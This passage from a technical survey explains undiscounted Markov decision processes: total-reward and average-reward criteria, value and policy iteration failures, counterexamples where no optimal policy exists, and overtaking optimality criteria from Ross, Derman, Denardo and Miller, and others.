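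Van der Wal and Peerzada both work through an example of Blackwell's that shows why the guarantee is a percentage. In state i, the agent can take 2^i − 1 and stop, or it can gamble, moving to state i + 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise ending with nothing. If it gambles k times and then takes the money, it expects 2^i − 2^(−k). This approaches 2^i as k grows, so V(i) = 2^i.

Taking the money always has a loss of exactly 1. Gambling has no loss, but an agent that always gambles is certain to lose a gamble eventually and end up with nothing. The expected value still available nevertheless stays at 2^i, because the prize doubles each time the chance of surviving halves. So the policy isn't equalizing even though the process ends with probability 1, which is possible because V is unbounded.

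A deterministic stationary policy either gambles in every state and earns 0, or takes the money in some state and falls short of V by 1 there. So no such policy is within, say, 0.5 of V in every state. But a policy that gambles below state n and takes the money from n onwards falls short by at most a fraction 2^(−n) of V in every state, as Ornstein's theorem guarantees.

Randomizing restores the additive guarantee in this example. An agent that gambles with probability p in every state falls short of V by (1 − p)/(1 − p/2), whatever the state, which is about 0.02 at p = 0.99. Van der Wal shows that randomizing no longer works after a small change to the example. He raises the prize to 2^i and adjusts the odds so that V(i) = 2^i(1 + 1/i), which makes the loss from taking the money 2^i/i. This loss grows without bound, so to stay within 1 of V the agent must take the money in state i with probability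 at most i/2^i. An agent that takes the money this rarely has expected earnings of at most 3i + 6 from state i. From state 10 that is at most 36, while V(10) is about 1,126.

Ornstein's theorem implies that in a positive model, if an optimal policy exists from each starting state, then a single stationary policy is optimal from all of them. Peerzada outlines Ornstein's argument, which the two conditions shorten. Removing every action that has a positive loss leaves V unchanged, because the optimal policies never use these actions. Applying the theorem with ε = 1/2 then gives a stationary policy f that earns at least half of V from every state. This policy is conserving because only conserving actions remain. It is also equalizing, because the value available after n steps is at most twice what f goes on to earn, which tends to zero. With the fixed button, "always wait" uses only the remaining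 actions but earns less than half of V.

The theorem does not carry over unchanged to uncountably many states. According to Peerzada, Ornstein constructed a system in which the agent can reach a goal from every state with probability arbitrarily close to 1, but every stationary policy has some state from which it succeeds with probability less than 1/2. Blackwell asked whether the set of states where a stationary policy does badly could at least be negligible. Frid (1970), in *On a problem of D. Blackwell from the theory of dynamic programming*, proved that for any probability distribution over starting states, some stationary policy earns at least 1 − ε of the value from a set of starting states with probability 1. Feinberg mentions that Manfred Schäl and William Sudderth later found a repairable gap in Frid's proof.

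When rewards can be positive or negative, a percentage of V can be meaningless. In Ornstein's three-state system V is 0, so a policy that earned 99% of V would have to be optimal. Van der Wal extended the theorem to models with mixed rewards in which every state with V ≤ 0 has a conserving action. Eugene Feinberg and Isaac Sonin then generalized it to all countable models that satisfy the General Convergence Condition, but they had to change both sides of the inequality. They compare f with the best value that stationary policies can achieve from each state, rather than with V, because no stationary policy comes near V in the one-state example. They measure the error as a share of an "excessive majorant", a function that is never below that stationary value and that no action can increase on average.

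### What value iteration computes

Value iteration, starting from zero, gives each state's best expected total reward over n steps after n rounds. Whether these totals approach V as n grows depends on how closely the problem with a long finite horizon resembles the one with an infinite horizon.

In a positive model, the n-step totals rise towards V, because ignoring the rewards after step n can only lower the total, by an amount that shrinks as n grows. Without discounting, though, there is no general bound on the error after n rounds. If the only reward comes on the agent's 1,000th step, the entry for the starting state stays at zero for 999 rounds and then jumps to its full value. The result also depends on the starting table. For the fixed button, an entry that starts at 0 reaches 1 after one round, but an entry that starts at 5 stays at 5.

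In a negative model, the totals from value iteration fall from zero but can converge to a limit above the optimal value V. Van der Wal repeats an example of Strauch's in which the agent must pay a bill of 1 but can choose any due date. It must choose some date, so V = −1. But with n steps to go, it can always choose a date beyond the horizon, so every round of value iteration gives 0. Strauch proved that this cannot happen with finitely many actions, since the agent then cannot keep choosing later due dates as the horizon grows.

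Value iteration can also be repaired by continuing to iterate from its limit. In Strauch's example, the limit is 0 at the start but −1 at every state from which the reward of −1 is still to come. Applying the operator once more gives −1 at the start, which is correct. In general, the agent may have to take a limit and resume iterating many times. Yu credits Ashok Maitra and Sudderth with the proof that this "transfinite" iteration always reaches V in negative models.

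With mixed rewards, value iteration can fail with only three states and two actions. In van der Wal's example, the agent can wait for a reward of 0 or collect 2, after which it receives −1 at the next step and the process ends. Collecting is therefore worth 1. But with n steps left, the agent does best by waiting until the last step and then collecting 2, because the −1 falls beyond the horizon. Value iteration therefore gives 2 after every round. The resulting values also solve the Bellman equation, because waiting preserves the incorrect 2 just as it preserves the incorrect 5 of the fixed button.

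Starting value iteration from pessimistic values avoids this error. Van der Wal proved that, under the General Convergence Condition, value iteration converges to V if each entry of the starting table lies between V and the best total the agent could get if only negative rewards counted. In the three-state example, the lowest such table has 0 where the agent can still wait and −1 where it has to lose 1. One round then gives the waiting state 2 − 1 = 1, its true value.

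Policy iteration computes a policy's value and then switches to actions that look better by that measure. Without discounting, it can fail. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare slides, it can stop at "pay now" in the example where waiting is free, because no single deviation looks better. In the fixed-button example, it can oscillate. If the current policy is to press, waiting looks equally good, so policy iteration may switch to "always wait". That policy is worth 0, so pressing looks better again, and the cycle repeats.

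## When does a best long-run average fail to exist?

The average-reward criterion divides reward by the number of steps, so it can often rank policies whose total rewards are infinite. Let Aₙ = E[r₁ + … + rₙ]/n be a policy's expected average reward over the first n steps. If Aₙ converges, its limit is the policy's gain.

The running average of the rewards may not converge. Suppose the rewards are one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. The running average is about 2/3 at the end of every long block of 1s and about 1/3 at the end of every long block of 0s. The stream's value is therefore 1/3 under the lower-limit form of the criterion and 2/3 under the upper-limit form. Papers on cost minimization usually use the upper limit, which is the pessimistic choice for costs. *Denumerable Undiscounted Semi-Markov Decision Processes with Unbounded Rewards*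 (Federgruen, Schweitzer and Tijms, 1983) also uses a stricter test, under which an optimal policy's lower limit must be at least as high as every other policy's upper limit.

Rewards over any finite stretch of time don't affect either form. If rewards lie between −M and M, changing the first k of them moves Aₙ by at most 2kM/n, which tends to zero as n grows. An agent that earns nothing for a million steps and then 1 per step has the same gain as one that earns 1 per step from the start. Sennott describes the criterion in *Average Reward Optimization Theory for Denumerable State Spaces* as a measure of what an agent can achieve far into the future. The fixed, rising and unbounded buttons give a reward only once, so every policy has gain 0 and is optimal, including never pressing.

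### The finite case

With finitely many states and actions, some deterministic stationary policy has the best gain from every starting state. Feinberg, Kasyanov and Paliichuk (2024), in *Average-Cost MDPs with Infinite State and Action Sets*, trace this result to work in the early 1960s by Blackwell, by Derman, and by Viskov and Shiryaev.

One proof uses discounting. A policy's discounted value multiplied by 1 − γ is a weighted average of A₁, A₂, A₃, …, in which Aₙ has weight (1 − γ)²nγ^(n−1). As γ approaches 1, the weight on any fixed set of early steps vanishes, so any limit of this weighted average lies between the lower and upper limits of Aₙ. In a finite model, some stationary policy f is discount-optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Its running averages converge to its gain, so (1 − γ) times its discounted value does too. No other policy has a higher discounted value for these γ,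 so the lower limit of another policy's average cannot exceed f's gain.

This settles the question for the lower-limit form. The same f is also optimal under every linear averaging rule whose result always lies between the lower and upper limits, by a theorem of Neyman that Flesch and colleagues cite. So in a finite model, the modeler does not have to choose between the two forms.

### When every discounted agent stops

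With infinitely many states, there may be no single policy that is discount-optimal for all γ near 1. Ross (1967), in *Non-Discounted Denumerable Markovian Decision Models*, gives an example in which the discounted and average criteria then conflict completely. Waiting has a cost of 1 per step. If the agent stops at step n, it incurs a cost of 1 for that step too, no cost for the next n steps, and then a cost of 2 per step forever.

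The discounted cost of stopping at step n has two parts. The first n payments of 1 add up to (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). The payments of 2 begin after 2n steps and add up to 2γ^(2n)/(1 − γ). Together they come to

(1 − γⁿ + 2γ^(2n))/(1 − γ).

Never stopping costs 1/(1 − γ), so stopping at step n costs less whenever 2γ^(2n) < γⁿ, which means γⁿ < 1/2. For any γ below 1, this holds once n is large enough. If x = γⁿ, the best stopping time minimizes 2x² − x, which is lowest at x = 1/4. At γ = 0.99, that means stopping at step 138, for a discounted cost of about 87.5 instead of 100. When the payments of 2 begin, they are discounted so heavily that they add less to the cost than the free steps save.

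A larger γ only postpones the stop. The best time to stop is step 13 at γ = 0.9 and step 1,386 at γ = 0.999. Every discount-optimal policy eventually stops, so its long-run average cost is 2, while never stopping has an average cost of 1. An average-optimal policy does exist here, which is to never stop. The discount-optimal policies converge to it as γ approaches 1, since they agree with it for longer and longer, but their average cost stays at 2.

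Ross also proved that this cannot happen if, as γ approaches 1, the optimal discounted cost from any other state exceeds the cost from the starting state by no more than some fixed amount. Discount-optimal policies are then nearly average-optimal from the starting state once γ is large enough. The stopping example violates this condition, since the state with payments of 2 costs about 112 more than the starting state at γ = 0.99 and about 1,125 more at γ = 0.999.

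### Climbing, and pausing on the way

In another of Ross's examples, the agent starts at level 0 and can climb through infinitely many levels. Staying at level i costs 1/(i + 1) per step, and climbing to the next level costs 1. The agent can also return to level 0 at a cost of 1, but never gains by doing so. With rewards defined as one minus the cost, this is almost the climbing example from Puterman's textbook.

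As in that example, no deterministic stationary policy is optimal, but the policy of staying i times at level i before climbing is optimal, with a long-run average cost of 0. By the time the agent leaves level 100, it has taken 5,151 steps at an average cost of about 0.038.

The agent doesn't need to count its stays. Ross points out that it can stay at level i with probability i/(i + 1) and climb otherwise, which gives the same expected number of stays. This randomized stationary policy also has an average cost of 0.

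The example also shows how the usual test for an optimal average can mislead. That test looks for a number g and a table h that satisfy

g + h(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) ],

where c is the cost of a step, g is the average cost, and h(s) measures how much more it costs to start in s than elsewhere. Derman proved that if h is bounded, any policy that takes minimizing actions is optimal. Ross's shorter proof adds up the equation over n steps. Every policy has an expected total cost of at least ng + h(s₁) − E[h(sₙ₊₁)], with equality if it always takes minimizing actions. Dividing by n removes the h terms, because they are bounded, and leaves g.

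On the staircase, g = 0 and h(i) = −i satisfy the equation, and the minimizing action is always to climb. Each climb costs 1 but also lowers h by 1, so the two cancel in the equation. The agent's average cost is still 1, not 0, because it never stops climbing, just as an agent that waits forever at the fixed button never collects its prize. The proof breaks down because h(sₙ₊₁) = −n, so h(sₙ₊₁)/n stays at −1 instead of tending to 0.

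Xia and colleagues modify the textbook example so that climbing is free and staying at level i costs 1/i. Two policies that agree on the first k levels then have average costs within 1/k of each other, so the average is a continuous function of the policy. Climbing forever is optimal. In Ross's version, the average jumps at "always climb", just as the rising button's payment jumps at "never press".

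The pausing trick works more generally. Ross proved that if every state has an action that leads directly back to the starting state, some deterministic time-dependent policy is optimal from that starting state. The agent takes a sequence of stationary policies whose average costs approach the greatest lower bound, and follows each one long enough for its average to settle before returning to the start and switching to the next. Each stretch must also be long enough that any costs the next policy may incur before its own average settles are small by comparison. The upper-limit and lower-limit forms also have the same best value in these models, because if a policy's running average is close to its lower limit after N steps, the agent can repeat those N steps forever, returning to the start after each round.

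### How much an agent may need to remember

Derman's 1966 paper contains an example of his own in which randomizing is enough. From state 0, the agent moves to state i with probability gᵢ. There it can stay or go back to state 0, and the cost per step in state i falls towards zero as i increases. Under a deterministic stationary policy that stays in some states, the agent eventually reaches one of them and remains there at a positive cost. If the policy stays in none, the agent keeps returning to state 0, and the average cost is again positive.

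Now suppose the agent leaves each state i with probability gᵢ, the same probability with which it draws that state. The expected stay is 1/gᵢ, so each state contributes gᵢ × 1/gᵢ = 1 to the mean time between visits to state 0. There are infinitely many states, so this mean is infinite, although the agent is certain to return. The long-run share of time it spends in any given state tends to 0, and its average cost is 0.

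Derman asked whether an agent might ever need a nonstationary policy, even if stationary policies can be randomized. Ross's report ends with an example in which it does. The agent incurs a cost of 1 whenever it is in state 0 and no cost elsewhere, so its average cost is one divided by the mean time between visits to state 0. From state 0 it moves to state 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays. In each later state i it can choose between two actions. The first moves it to i + 1 or back to 0 with equal probability, and the second keeps it away from 0 for another 2^i steps on average.

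If the agent always settles at state i, the mean time between visits is 3 − 2^(1−i), which gives 2, 2.5 and 2.75 for the first three states. If it never settles, the mean time is 2. A randomized stationary policy yields a weighted average of these numbers, which is below 3, so its average cost is above 1/3. The agent can reach 1/3 by settling at state 1 for a long period, then at state 2 for a longer one, and so on. A stationary policy can't do this because it chooses actions using only the current state. On the staircase, the current level showed the agent's progress, but here the agent returns to state 0 each round, so a stationary policy must behave the same way every round.

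Fisher and Ross (1968) answered a question of this kind from Derman in *An Example in Denumerable Decision Processes*. Hordijk (1973), in *A Sufficient Condition for the Existence of an Optimal Policy*, calls their example striking because it is so regular. Under every deterministic stationary policy, the agent can get from any state to any other and has a finite mean return time to each. Hordijk's simplified version shows that the long-run average can still be discontinuous. An agent that always gambles spends a third of its time in state 0, but for an agent that gambles only below state n and settles from state n on, this share tends to a sixth as n grows.

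These examples all have an optimal policy of some kind, but Maitra's example, from which the rising annuity comes, has none. The agent can bring the average cost as close to 0 as it likes by leaving the line later. But no policy reaches 0, because any policy with some chance of leaving has a positive expected average cost, and one that never leaves has an average cost of 1.

| Example | Greatest lower bound on average cost | Does a deterministic stationary policy attain it? | Does a randomized stationary policy attain it? | Does any policy attain it? |
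|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross's staircase | 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Derman's lottery | 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ross's return times | 1/3 | No | No | Yes |
| Maitra's line | 0 | No | No | No |

### Three states and a continuum of actions

An optimal policy can also fail to exist with finitely many states if the agent has infinitely many actions. Feinberg, Kasyanov and Paliichuk cite examples by Bather, by Chitashvili, and by Dynkin and Yushkevich. In these examples, no optimal policy exists even though the action sets are compact, costs do not depend on actions, and the transition probabilities vary continuously with the action.

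A best long-run average can fail to exist in a process with only three states. The waiting state costs 1 per step, the good state costs nothing, and the bad state costs 1 per step. The agent can never leave the good or bad state once it enters. At each step in the waiting state, the agent chooses a number a from 0 to 1/2. It then moves to the good state with probability a, moves to the bad state with probability a², and otherwise keeps waiting.

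If the agent always chooses the same a above zero, it ends up in the good state with probability a/(a + a²) = 1/(1 + a). Its average cost is a/(1 + a), or about 0.091 at a = 0.1 and 0.0099 at a = 0.01. A smaller positive a always gives a lower average cost, but at a = 0 the agent waits forever and averages 1. Varying a over time does not bring the average to 0, because the agent would have to be certain to reach the good state, and the first time it chooses a positive a it already risks the bad one. The long-run average is discontinuous at a = 0 even though the one-step probabilities are continuous there.

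### Conditions that restore an optimum

Feinberg (1975), in *On finite state Markovian decision processes with compact decision sets*, proved that such finite-state models have a stationary optimal policy if transitions are continuous, rewards are upper semicontinuous, and either of two further conditions holds. The first is that each stationary policy eventually confines the process to a single group of recurring states, which is the same wherever the process starts. The second is that the transition probabilities available in each state form a set with finitely many extreme points (corners). In the three-state example, these probabilities lie on a curve with infinitely many extreme points. If the risk of the bad state were a/10 instead of a², they would lie on a line segment, which has only two. Every positive a would then be optimal, because each would lead to the good state with probability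 10/11.

Bather (1973), in *Optimal decision procedures for finite Markov chains. Part I*, proposed classifying states by whether the agent can get from one to another. A model is communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. A communicating model with finitely many states and the same kind of continuity always has a stationary optimal policy. The three-state example is not communicating because the bad state has no exit. If the agent had even a 1-in-1,000 chance per step of getting back, any constant positive a would eventually take it to the good state, and the detours would not affect its average.

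With countably many states, this is not enough. Ross's staircase is communicating, because the agent can always return to level 0, but no deterministic stationary policy is optimal. The conditions for countable models therefore also limit how far the process can drift. Federgruen and colleagues require a finite set of states that the agent reaches in finite expected time under every stationary policy, with limits on the rewards it collects on the way. The recurring states in this set must be able to reach one another. Under these conditions, the average-reward version of the equation for g and h has a solution, and an optimal stationary policy exists if that solution meets a further regularity condition.

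Ross's condition is stricter but easy to interpret. Suppose that the process moves to state 0 with probability at least α, whatever the state and action. One can then picture each step as starting with a coin toss that comes up heads with probability α and sends the process to state 0. The mean time between heads is 1/α, and each toss comes up tails with probability 1 − α. The average cost of a stationary policy is therefore α times its discounted cost from state 0, with discount factor 1 − α, in a process that uses the transition probabilities given tails. With α = 0.01, minimizing the average cost is equivalent to minimizing a discounted cost with γ = 0.99, and that problem has a stationary optimal policy when costs are bounded and each state has finitely many actions.

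Hordijk's condition limits drift directly by requiring that, for every ε > 0, a single finite set of states contain the next state with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the current state and action. If, in addition, no stationary policy produces two disjoint sets of states that the process can never leave, then any limit of discount-optimal policies as γ tends to 1 is average-optimal. Hordijk applies this result to a warehouse that can owe its customers any number of items.

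A more general approach compares discounted costs across states. Sennott (1989) gave conditions on the optimal discounted costs that guarantee an average-optimal stationary policy even when costs are unbounded, as in a queue with unlimited waiting room. Manfred Schäl's version also covers uncountable state spaces. Let v(s) be the lowest discounted cost from state s, let m be the greatest lower bound of v over all states, and let u(s) = v(s) − m. Schäl requires that some policy have a finite average cost from some state, and that u(s) stay bounded in each state as γ approaches 1. The staircase fails the second condition because m = 0 and the cost from level 0 grows without bound, from about 18 at γ = 0.99 to about 198 at γ = 0.9999.

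When u does stay bounded, and the costs and transitions satisfy suitable continuity assumptions, the discounted Bellman equation yields in the limit a nonnegative function u, a number w and a stationary policy whose actions satisfy

c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) u(s′) ≤ w + u(s).

Applying this n times shows that the policy's total cost over n steps is at most nw + u(s), so its long-run average cost is at most w. No policy can do better, because w is also a limit of (1 − γ)m. The function u may be unbounded above, since the proof only drops a nonnegative term. The argument fails for the staircase solution h(i) = −i because it is unbounded below.

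Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zadoianchuk (2012), in *Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes with Weakly Continuous Transition Probabilities*, weakened Schäl's condition by allowing u(s) in each state to be unbounded as γ approaches 1, as long as it does not tend to infinity. They also observe that under every sufficient condition then known for infinite-state models, the best average is the same from every starting state. Those conditions therefore exclude Maitra's line, where each exit fixes a different average cost.

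Feinberg, Kasyanov and Paliichuk instead fix one sequence of discount factors tending to 1 and require only that u(s) not tend to infinity along it in any state s. This condition is weaker than Schäl's but not weaker than the 2012 one. The 2012 condition already guarantees an optimal policy, but the new one leads to additional results. If (1 − γ)m approaches its lower limit along the sequence, the inequality above holds with w equal to that limit rather than the upper limit. If u also converges in every state along the sequence and meets further continuity and integrability conditions, the inequality becomes an equation.

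## Why can overtaking comparisons leave no best policy?

Rewards over any finite stretch of time do not affect the long-run average, or gain, so two policies with the same gain can differ by a million in accumulated reward at every date after the first. Overtaking criteria capture that difference by comparing accumulated rewards date by date.

Overtaking comparisons come from the economics of saving. In 1928 Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He refused to discount the enjoyment of later generations, so the total he wanted to maximize could be infinite. Instead, he assumed a highest attainable level of enjoyment, which he called bliss, and minimized the total shortfall from it. In 1965 Carl Christian von Weizsäcker compared plans directly, by the difference between their accumulated utilities up to each date. David Gale applied such comparisons to economies with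 many sectors. *A Note on Optimal Development in a Multi-sector Nonconvex Economy* (Majumdar and Peleg, 1992) describes the main result of his 1967 paper as a proof that a best plan exists. Arthur Veinott introduced an averaged version of the comparison to MDPs in 1966.

### Two definitions and several names

Let Lₙ be a policy's expected total reward over the first n steps minus a rival's. Under the catching-up criterion, a policy is optimal if the lower limit of Lₙ is at least zero against every rival. The strict overtaking criterion is stricter, requiring that Lₙ eventually stays at or above zero against every rival.

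The catching-up criterion and the strict criterion differ when one policy's total reward trails another's by an amount that shrinks to zero. For example, after n steps the reward stream 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … is behind the stream 1, 0, 0, 0, … by 2^(−n). The catching-up criterion treats the streams as equally good because this gap shrinks to zero, but the strict criterion ranks 1, 0, 0, 0, … higher because the gap is positive at every step.

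Papers use these names inconsistently. Jonsson, like most authors on MDPs, calls the catching-up criterion "overtaking optimality". *Non-Existence of Optimal Programs in Continuous Time* (Fabbri, Faggian and Freni, 2016) does the same, and calls a plan "weakly overtaking" or "maximal" if only the upper limit of its lead has to be at least zero. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2019) calls a policy "overtaking optimal" if no rival overtakes it, which is a much weaker requirement. A theorem can therefore hold under one paper's definition and fail under another's. For example, *Sporadic Overtaking Optimality in Markov Decision Problems* (Flesch, Predtetchinski and Solan, 2017) proves that every finite process with deterministic transitions has a policy that no deterministic rival beats on all long horizons, but some of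 these processes have no catching-up optimal policy.

### Three states and two actions

One example is the three-state process that Jonsson adapted from Denardo and Miller, in which the lead alternated between two streams when one reward was set to 1. Let that reward be any number c. In the first state, the agent either earns 2 and moves to the second state, or earns c and moves to the third. From then on it alternates between the second and third states whatever it does, earning 0 each time it leaves the second and 2 each time it leaves the third. The first choice yields u = 2, 0, 2, 0, …, and the second yields v, which is c followed by u.

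The lead of u over v is 2 − c after every odd step and −c after every even step. Its lower limit is −c, and the lower limit of v's lead over u is c − 2. If 0 < c < 2, both limits are negative, so neither choice catches up with the other and the process has no optimal policy. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a policy that picks u with probability q has a lead over v that alternates between q(2 − c) and −qc.

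The naming game had no best choice because it offered infinitely many options. Here there are only two, but each agent collects its 2s while the other collects nothing. Whoever collected last is ahead, so the ranking depends on when one stops counting, and an infinite horizon has no stopping date. The conflict disappears only at the ends of the range. If c = 0, the lead of u alternates between 2 and 0, so u is optimal. If c = 2, v is optimal.

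### Averaging the lead

Veinott's criterion, average overtaking, replaces Lₙ with its running average (L₁ + … + Lₙ)/n and requires the lower limit of that average to be at least zero. In the example, the average tends to 1 − c, halfway between 2 − c and −c, so u is optimal if c is at most 1, and v is optimal if c is at least 1. This makes sense because postponing a stream that averages 1 per step by one step loses the agent 1 on average, and the agent receives c in return.

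Denardo and Miller (1968), in *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting*, confirmed Veinott's conjecture that a finite process always has a stationary optimal policy under this criterion. Lippman (1969), in *Criterion Equivalence in Discrete Dynamic Programming*, showed that in finite processes the criterion selects the same policies as 0-discount optimality, which compares gain first and then bias. According to Jonsson, an average-overtaking optimal policy is still 0-discount optimal when there are infinitely many states, but the converse need not hold.

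One argument for averaging is that a little noise has nearly the same effect. Suppose that in the second and third states the agent has a 1% chance per step of staying put, and still earns that state's reward. The effect of starting out of phase then gradually fades. The lead of u over v still swings at first, but it settles at about 0.99 − c after a few hundred steps. The catching-up criterion can now rank the two choices, and it gives almost the same ranking as average overtaking does in the original process.

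Average overtaking, though, in effect treats all stopping dates as equally likely. With c = 0.9, it selects u, which is behind by 0.9 after every even step, so u is the wrong choice if the process will stop at an unknown even date.

Average overtaking can also miss a difference that matters under the catching-up criterion, as Jonsson points out. Suppose one stream's reward is 1 higher than another's at steps 2, 4, 8, 16, … and 1 lower at the step after each of these. Its cumulative reward is then 1 higher after steps 2, 4, 8, 16, … and equal after all other steps. The first stream is never behind and the second is behind by 1 infinitely often, so the catching-up criterion ranks the first strictly higher. But the steps at which the first stream leads become so rare that its average lead tends to zero, which makes the two streams equal under average overtaking.

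### Failure without a cycle

The alternation in that example is built into the transitions, which may suggest that only periodic processes cause trouble. The average-reward equation for g and h shows why this is wrong. With rewards instead of costs, its right-hand side is a maximum, g is the best gain and h(s) measures the advantage of being in state s. Call the amount by which an action falls short of that maximum its loss. If the equation holds with the same g in every state, adding it up over n steps gives

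E[r₁ + … + rₙ] = ng + h(s₁) − E[losses through step n] − E[h(sₙ₊₁)].

Two policies without losses can therefore differ only in the last term. At any given date, the agent that has used up more of its advantage is ahead. If an agent can choose when to use up its advantage, its lead can swing even when no stationary policy produces a cycle.

Overtaking comparisons can leave no best policy even in a process with two states. In the poor state, the agent can spend, which earns 1 and makes it rich at the next step with probability 1/2, or invest, which earns 0 and makes it rich with probability 3/4. In the rich state, it has only one action, which earns 6 and keeps it rich with probability 1/4. The equation holds with g = 3, h(poor) = 0 and h(rich) = 4, and both actions in the poor state have zero loss, so every policy averages 3 per step. No stationary policy is periodic, because each action can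 lead to either state.

Now let one agent always spend when poor, and let another invest at odd steps and spend at even ones. Both start poor.

| Step | Total if the agent always spends | Total if it invests at odd steps | Lead of the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 4.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 7.38 | 6.63 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 10.41 | 10.59 | 0.19 |

In the long run, this lead alternates between about −0.69 and 0.17. The second agent is ahead after each even step because it has just collected the return on the previous step's investment without making a new one.

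No policy is catching-up optimal here. An agent that always spends is rich with a probability that tends to 0.4. To catch up with it, another policy's probability of being rich must not keep exceeding 0.4 by any fixed margin. But an agent that is rich with probability x at one step is rich with probability at least 0.5 − x/4 at the next, so a probability below 0.4 is followed by one above 0.4. The policy's probability must therefore converge to 0.4. The alternating agent's probability drops to about 0.36 after every even step, which repeatedly puts it 0.17 ahead of any such policy. Always spending is optimal under average overtaking, where the alternating agent's average lead is about −0.26.

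*On the Iterative Method of Dynamic Programming* (Brown, 1965) gives a finite-horizon example of this kind of behavior, in which the only policy that is optimal for every number of remaining steps alternates forever between two decision rules. The two-state process has the same pattern: a poor agent should spend at the last step, invest at the one before, spend at the one before that, and so on. This rule counts back from the end, so an agent whose process never ends cannot follow it. Brown also proved that some stationary policy stays within a fixed amount of the best n-step total, however large n is. In the two-state process, always spending from the poor state never falls short by more than 0.25.

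The best n-step total can approach a straight line in n even when no single policy stays near that line. From the poor state, for example, the best total approaches 3n − 10/7. Schweitzer and Federgruen (1977), in *The Asymptotic Behavior of Undiscounted Value Iteration in Markov Decision Problems*, found necessary and sufficient conditions for the best n-step total minus n times the gain to converge. In Denardo and Miller's example, this difference alternates between 1 and c.

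Nowak and Vega-Amaya (1999) report in *A counterexample on overtaking optimality* that Brown constructed an aperiodic process with no overtaking optimal policy, stationary or not, although one stationary policy beats all the other stationary ones. They then gave an aperiodic example in which no policy is best even among the stationary ones. Their process is geometrically ergodic, which means that the influence of the starting state fades at least exponentially over time.

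With finitely many states and actions, a failure of that second kind can occur only under the strict criterion. The lead of one stationary policy over another with the same gain converges to the difference between their biases, and some stationary policy has the largest bias from every state. But when two policies have the same bias, the lead can keep changing sign forever as it converges to zero. Suppose an agent can either earn 0 and move to state X or earn 2 and move to state Y. X pays 3 per visit and Y pays 0, and from either state the process switches to the other with probability 3/4. The lead of the first choice over the second is −2, 1, −1/2, 1/4, …. Neither choice stays ahead from any date on, so neither is optimal under the strict criterion, but both are optimal under the catching-up criterion.

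Economists found similar failures in models of growth. A golden rule is a capital stock that sustains the highest steady level of consumption. According to Fabbri and colleagues, Gale had already shown that a best plan may not exist if there is more than one golden rule. William Brock proved in 1970 that if the golden rule is unique, some plan meets the weaker, upper-limit criterion. Bezalel Peleg then pointed out that an example in Brock's paper has no catching-up optimal plan.

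Fabbri and colleagues constructed a continuous-time example with two capital goods and one consumption good. The golden rule sustains consumption of 2/9, and an economy that starts close to it can cycle around it forever with the same average consumption. At any positive discount rate, such a cycle is optimal if the economy starts close enough to the golden rule. Without discounting, no plan is catching-up optimal from any starting point near the golden rule. As in the two-state process, an economy's accumulated consumption looks best when it has run down its capital. One capital good is enough for such a failure in discrete time, but the example confirmed a 1976 conjecture by Brock and Alain Haurie that continuous time requires at least two.

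### When an optimal policy exists

The formula for the n-step total also gives a sufficient condition for an optimal policy to exist. Suppose a process has finitely many states and actions, and the average-reward equation holds with the same g in every state. If each state has exactly one action without loss, and the state probabilities under these actions converge to the same limits from every starting state, then the policy that takes these actions is optimal, even under the strict criterion.

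Every other action has a loss of at least some fixed δ. If a rival policy's expected number of such actions is infinite, it falls behind without limit. If that number is finite, the probability that the rival takes any more of them tends to zero, so it eventually behaves like the lossless policy and its E[h(sₙ₊₁)] tends to the same limit. The lossless policy's lead over this rival therefore converges to the rival's total expected loss. If that loss is positive, the lead is positive from some date on. If it is zero, the rival has taken the same actions all along and the lead is always zero.

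Lowering the reward for investing from 0 to −0.1 in the two-state process makes always spending optimal, because investing then has a loss of 0.1 and the alternating agent falls further and further behind. That process therefore lacks a best policy only because two actions are exactly tied. Denardo and Miller's example doesn't depend on such a tie, since it has no best policy for any c between 0 and 2, but its state probabilities never converge.

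Eric Denardo and Uriel Rothblum published sufficient conditions for finite processes in 1979. Leizarowitz (1996), in *Overtaking and Almost-Sure Optimality for Infinite Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, derived both sufficient and necessary conditions from the average-reward equation. He also compared policies on individual runs of the process, where a policy must do at least as well as the alternatives with probability 1, not just in expectation.

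### The cake-eating problem

In a problem usually credited to Gale, nothing oscillates and there is still no best plan. An agent has one cake, which never spoils, and eating a slice of size x gives utility x/(1 + x). The first bites of a slice are worth more than the later ones, so the agent prefers many small slices to one large one. If it divides the cake equally over n days, it gets

n × (1/n)/(1 + 1/n) = n/(n + 1).

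The total is 1/2 for one day, 2/3 for two and 10/11 for ten. Thinner slices always give a higher total, and the least upper bound is 1. No plan reaches 1, because a slice of size x always gives less than x. As the slices get thinner, the plans approach eating nothing, which gives 0.

Every plan is therefore overtaken by another. If a plan has total utility U, the agent can choose n so large that n/(n + 1) exceeds U, and from day n on the equal division over n days is ahead by at least the difference. Averaging the lead over time doesn't change this, because the lead converges to a positive number. Weakening the definition of optimality to require only that a plan not be overtaken doesn't help either, since every plan is.

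Under the total-reward criterion, a remaining piece of size y has value y. Eating a slice of size x loses x²/(1 + x) of that value, so only abstaining loses nothing. An agent that always abstains is conserving but not equalizing, like one that never presses the fixed button.

Discounting gives the problem a solution. At γ = 0.9, the best plan finishes the cake in six slices, from about a third of the cake on the first day down to 2% on the sixth. At γ = 0.99, the best plan takes 20 days, and as γ approaches 1 the slices become thinner without limit. A small penalty per meal also works. With a penalty of 0.01 in utility, the agent should eat nine equal slices. If utility were equal to x, the agent would gain nothing from dividing the cake, and any plan that finished it would be optimal.

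### Reaching a target

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues study agents that want to reach a target state in a finite process. If an agent receives a reward of 1 only when it first arrives, its expected accumulated reward up to a date is the probability that it has arrived by then. If two policies are both certain to reach the target eventually, the difference between their probabilities tends to zero, so the catching-up criterion ranks them equally. The strict comparison can still rank one above the other because, in their terms, one policy overtakes another if its probability of having arrived is strictly higher at every date from some point on.

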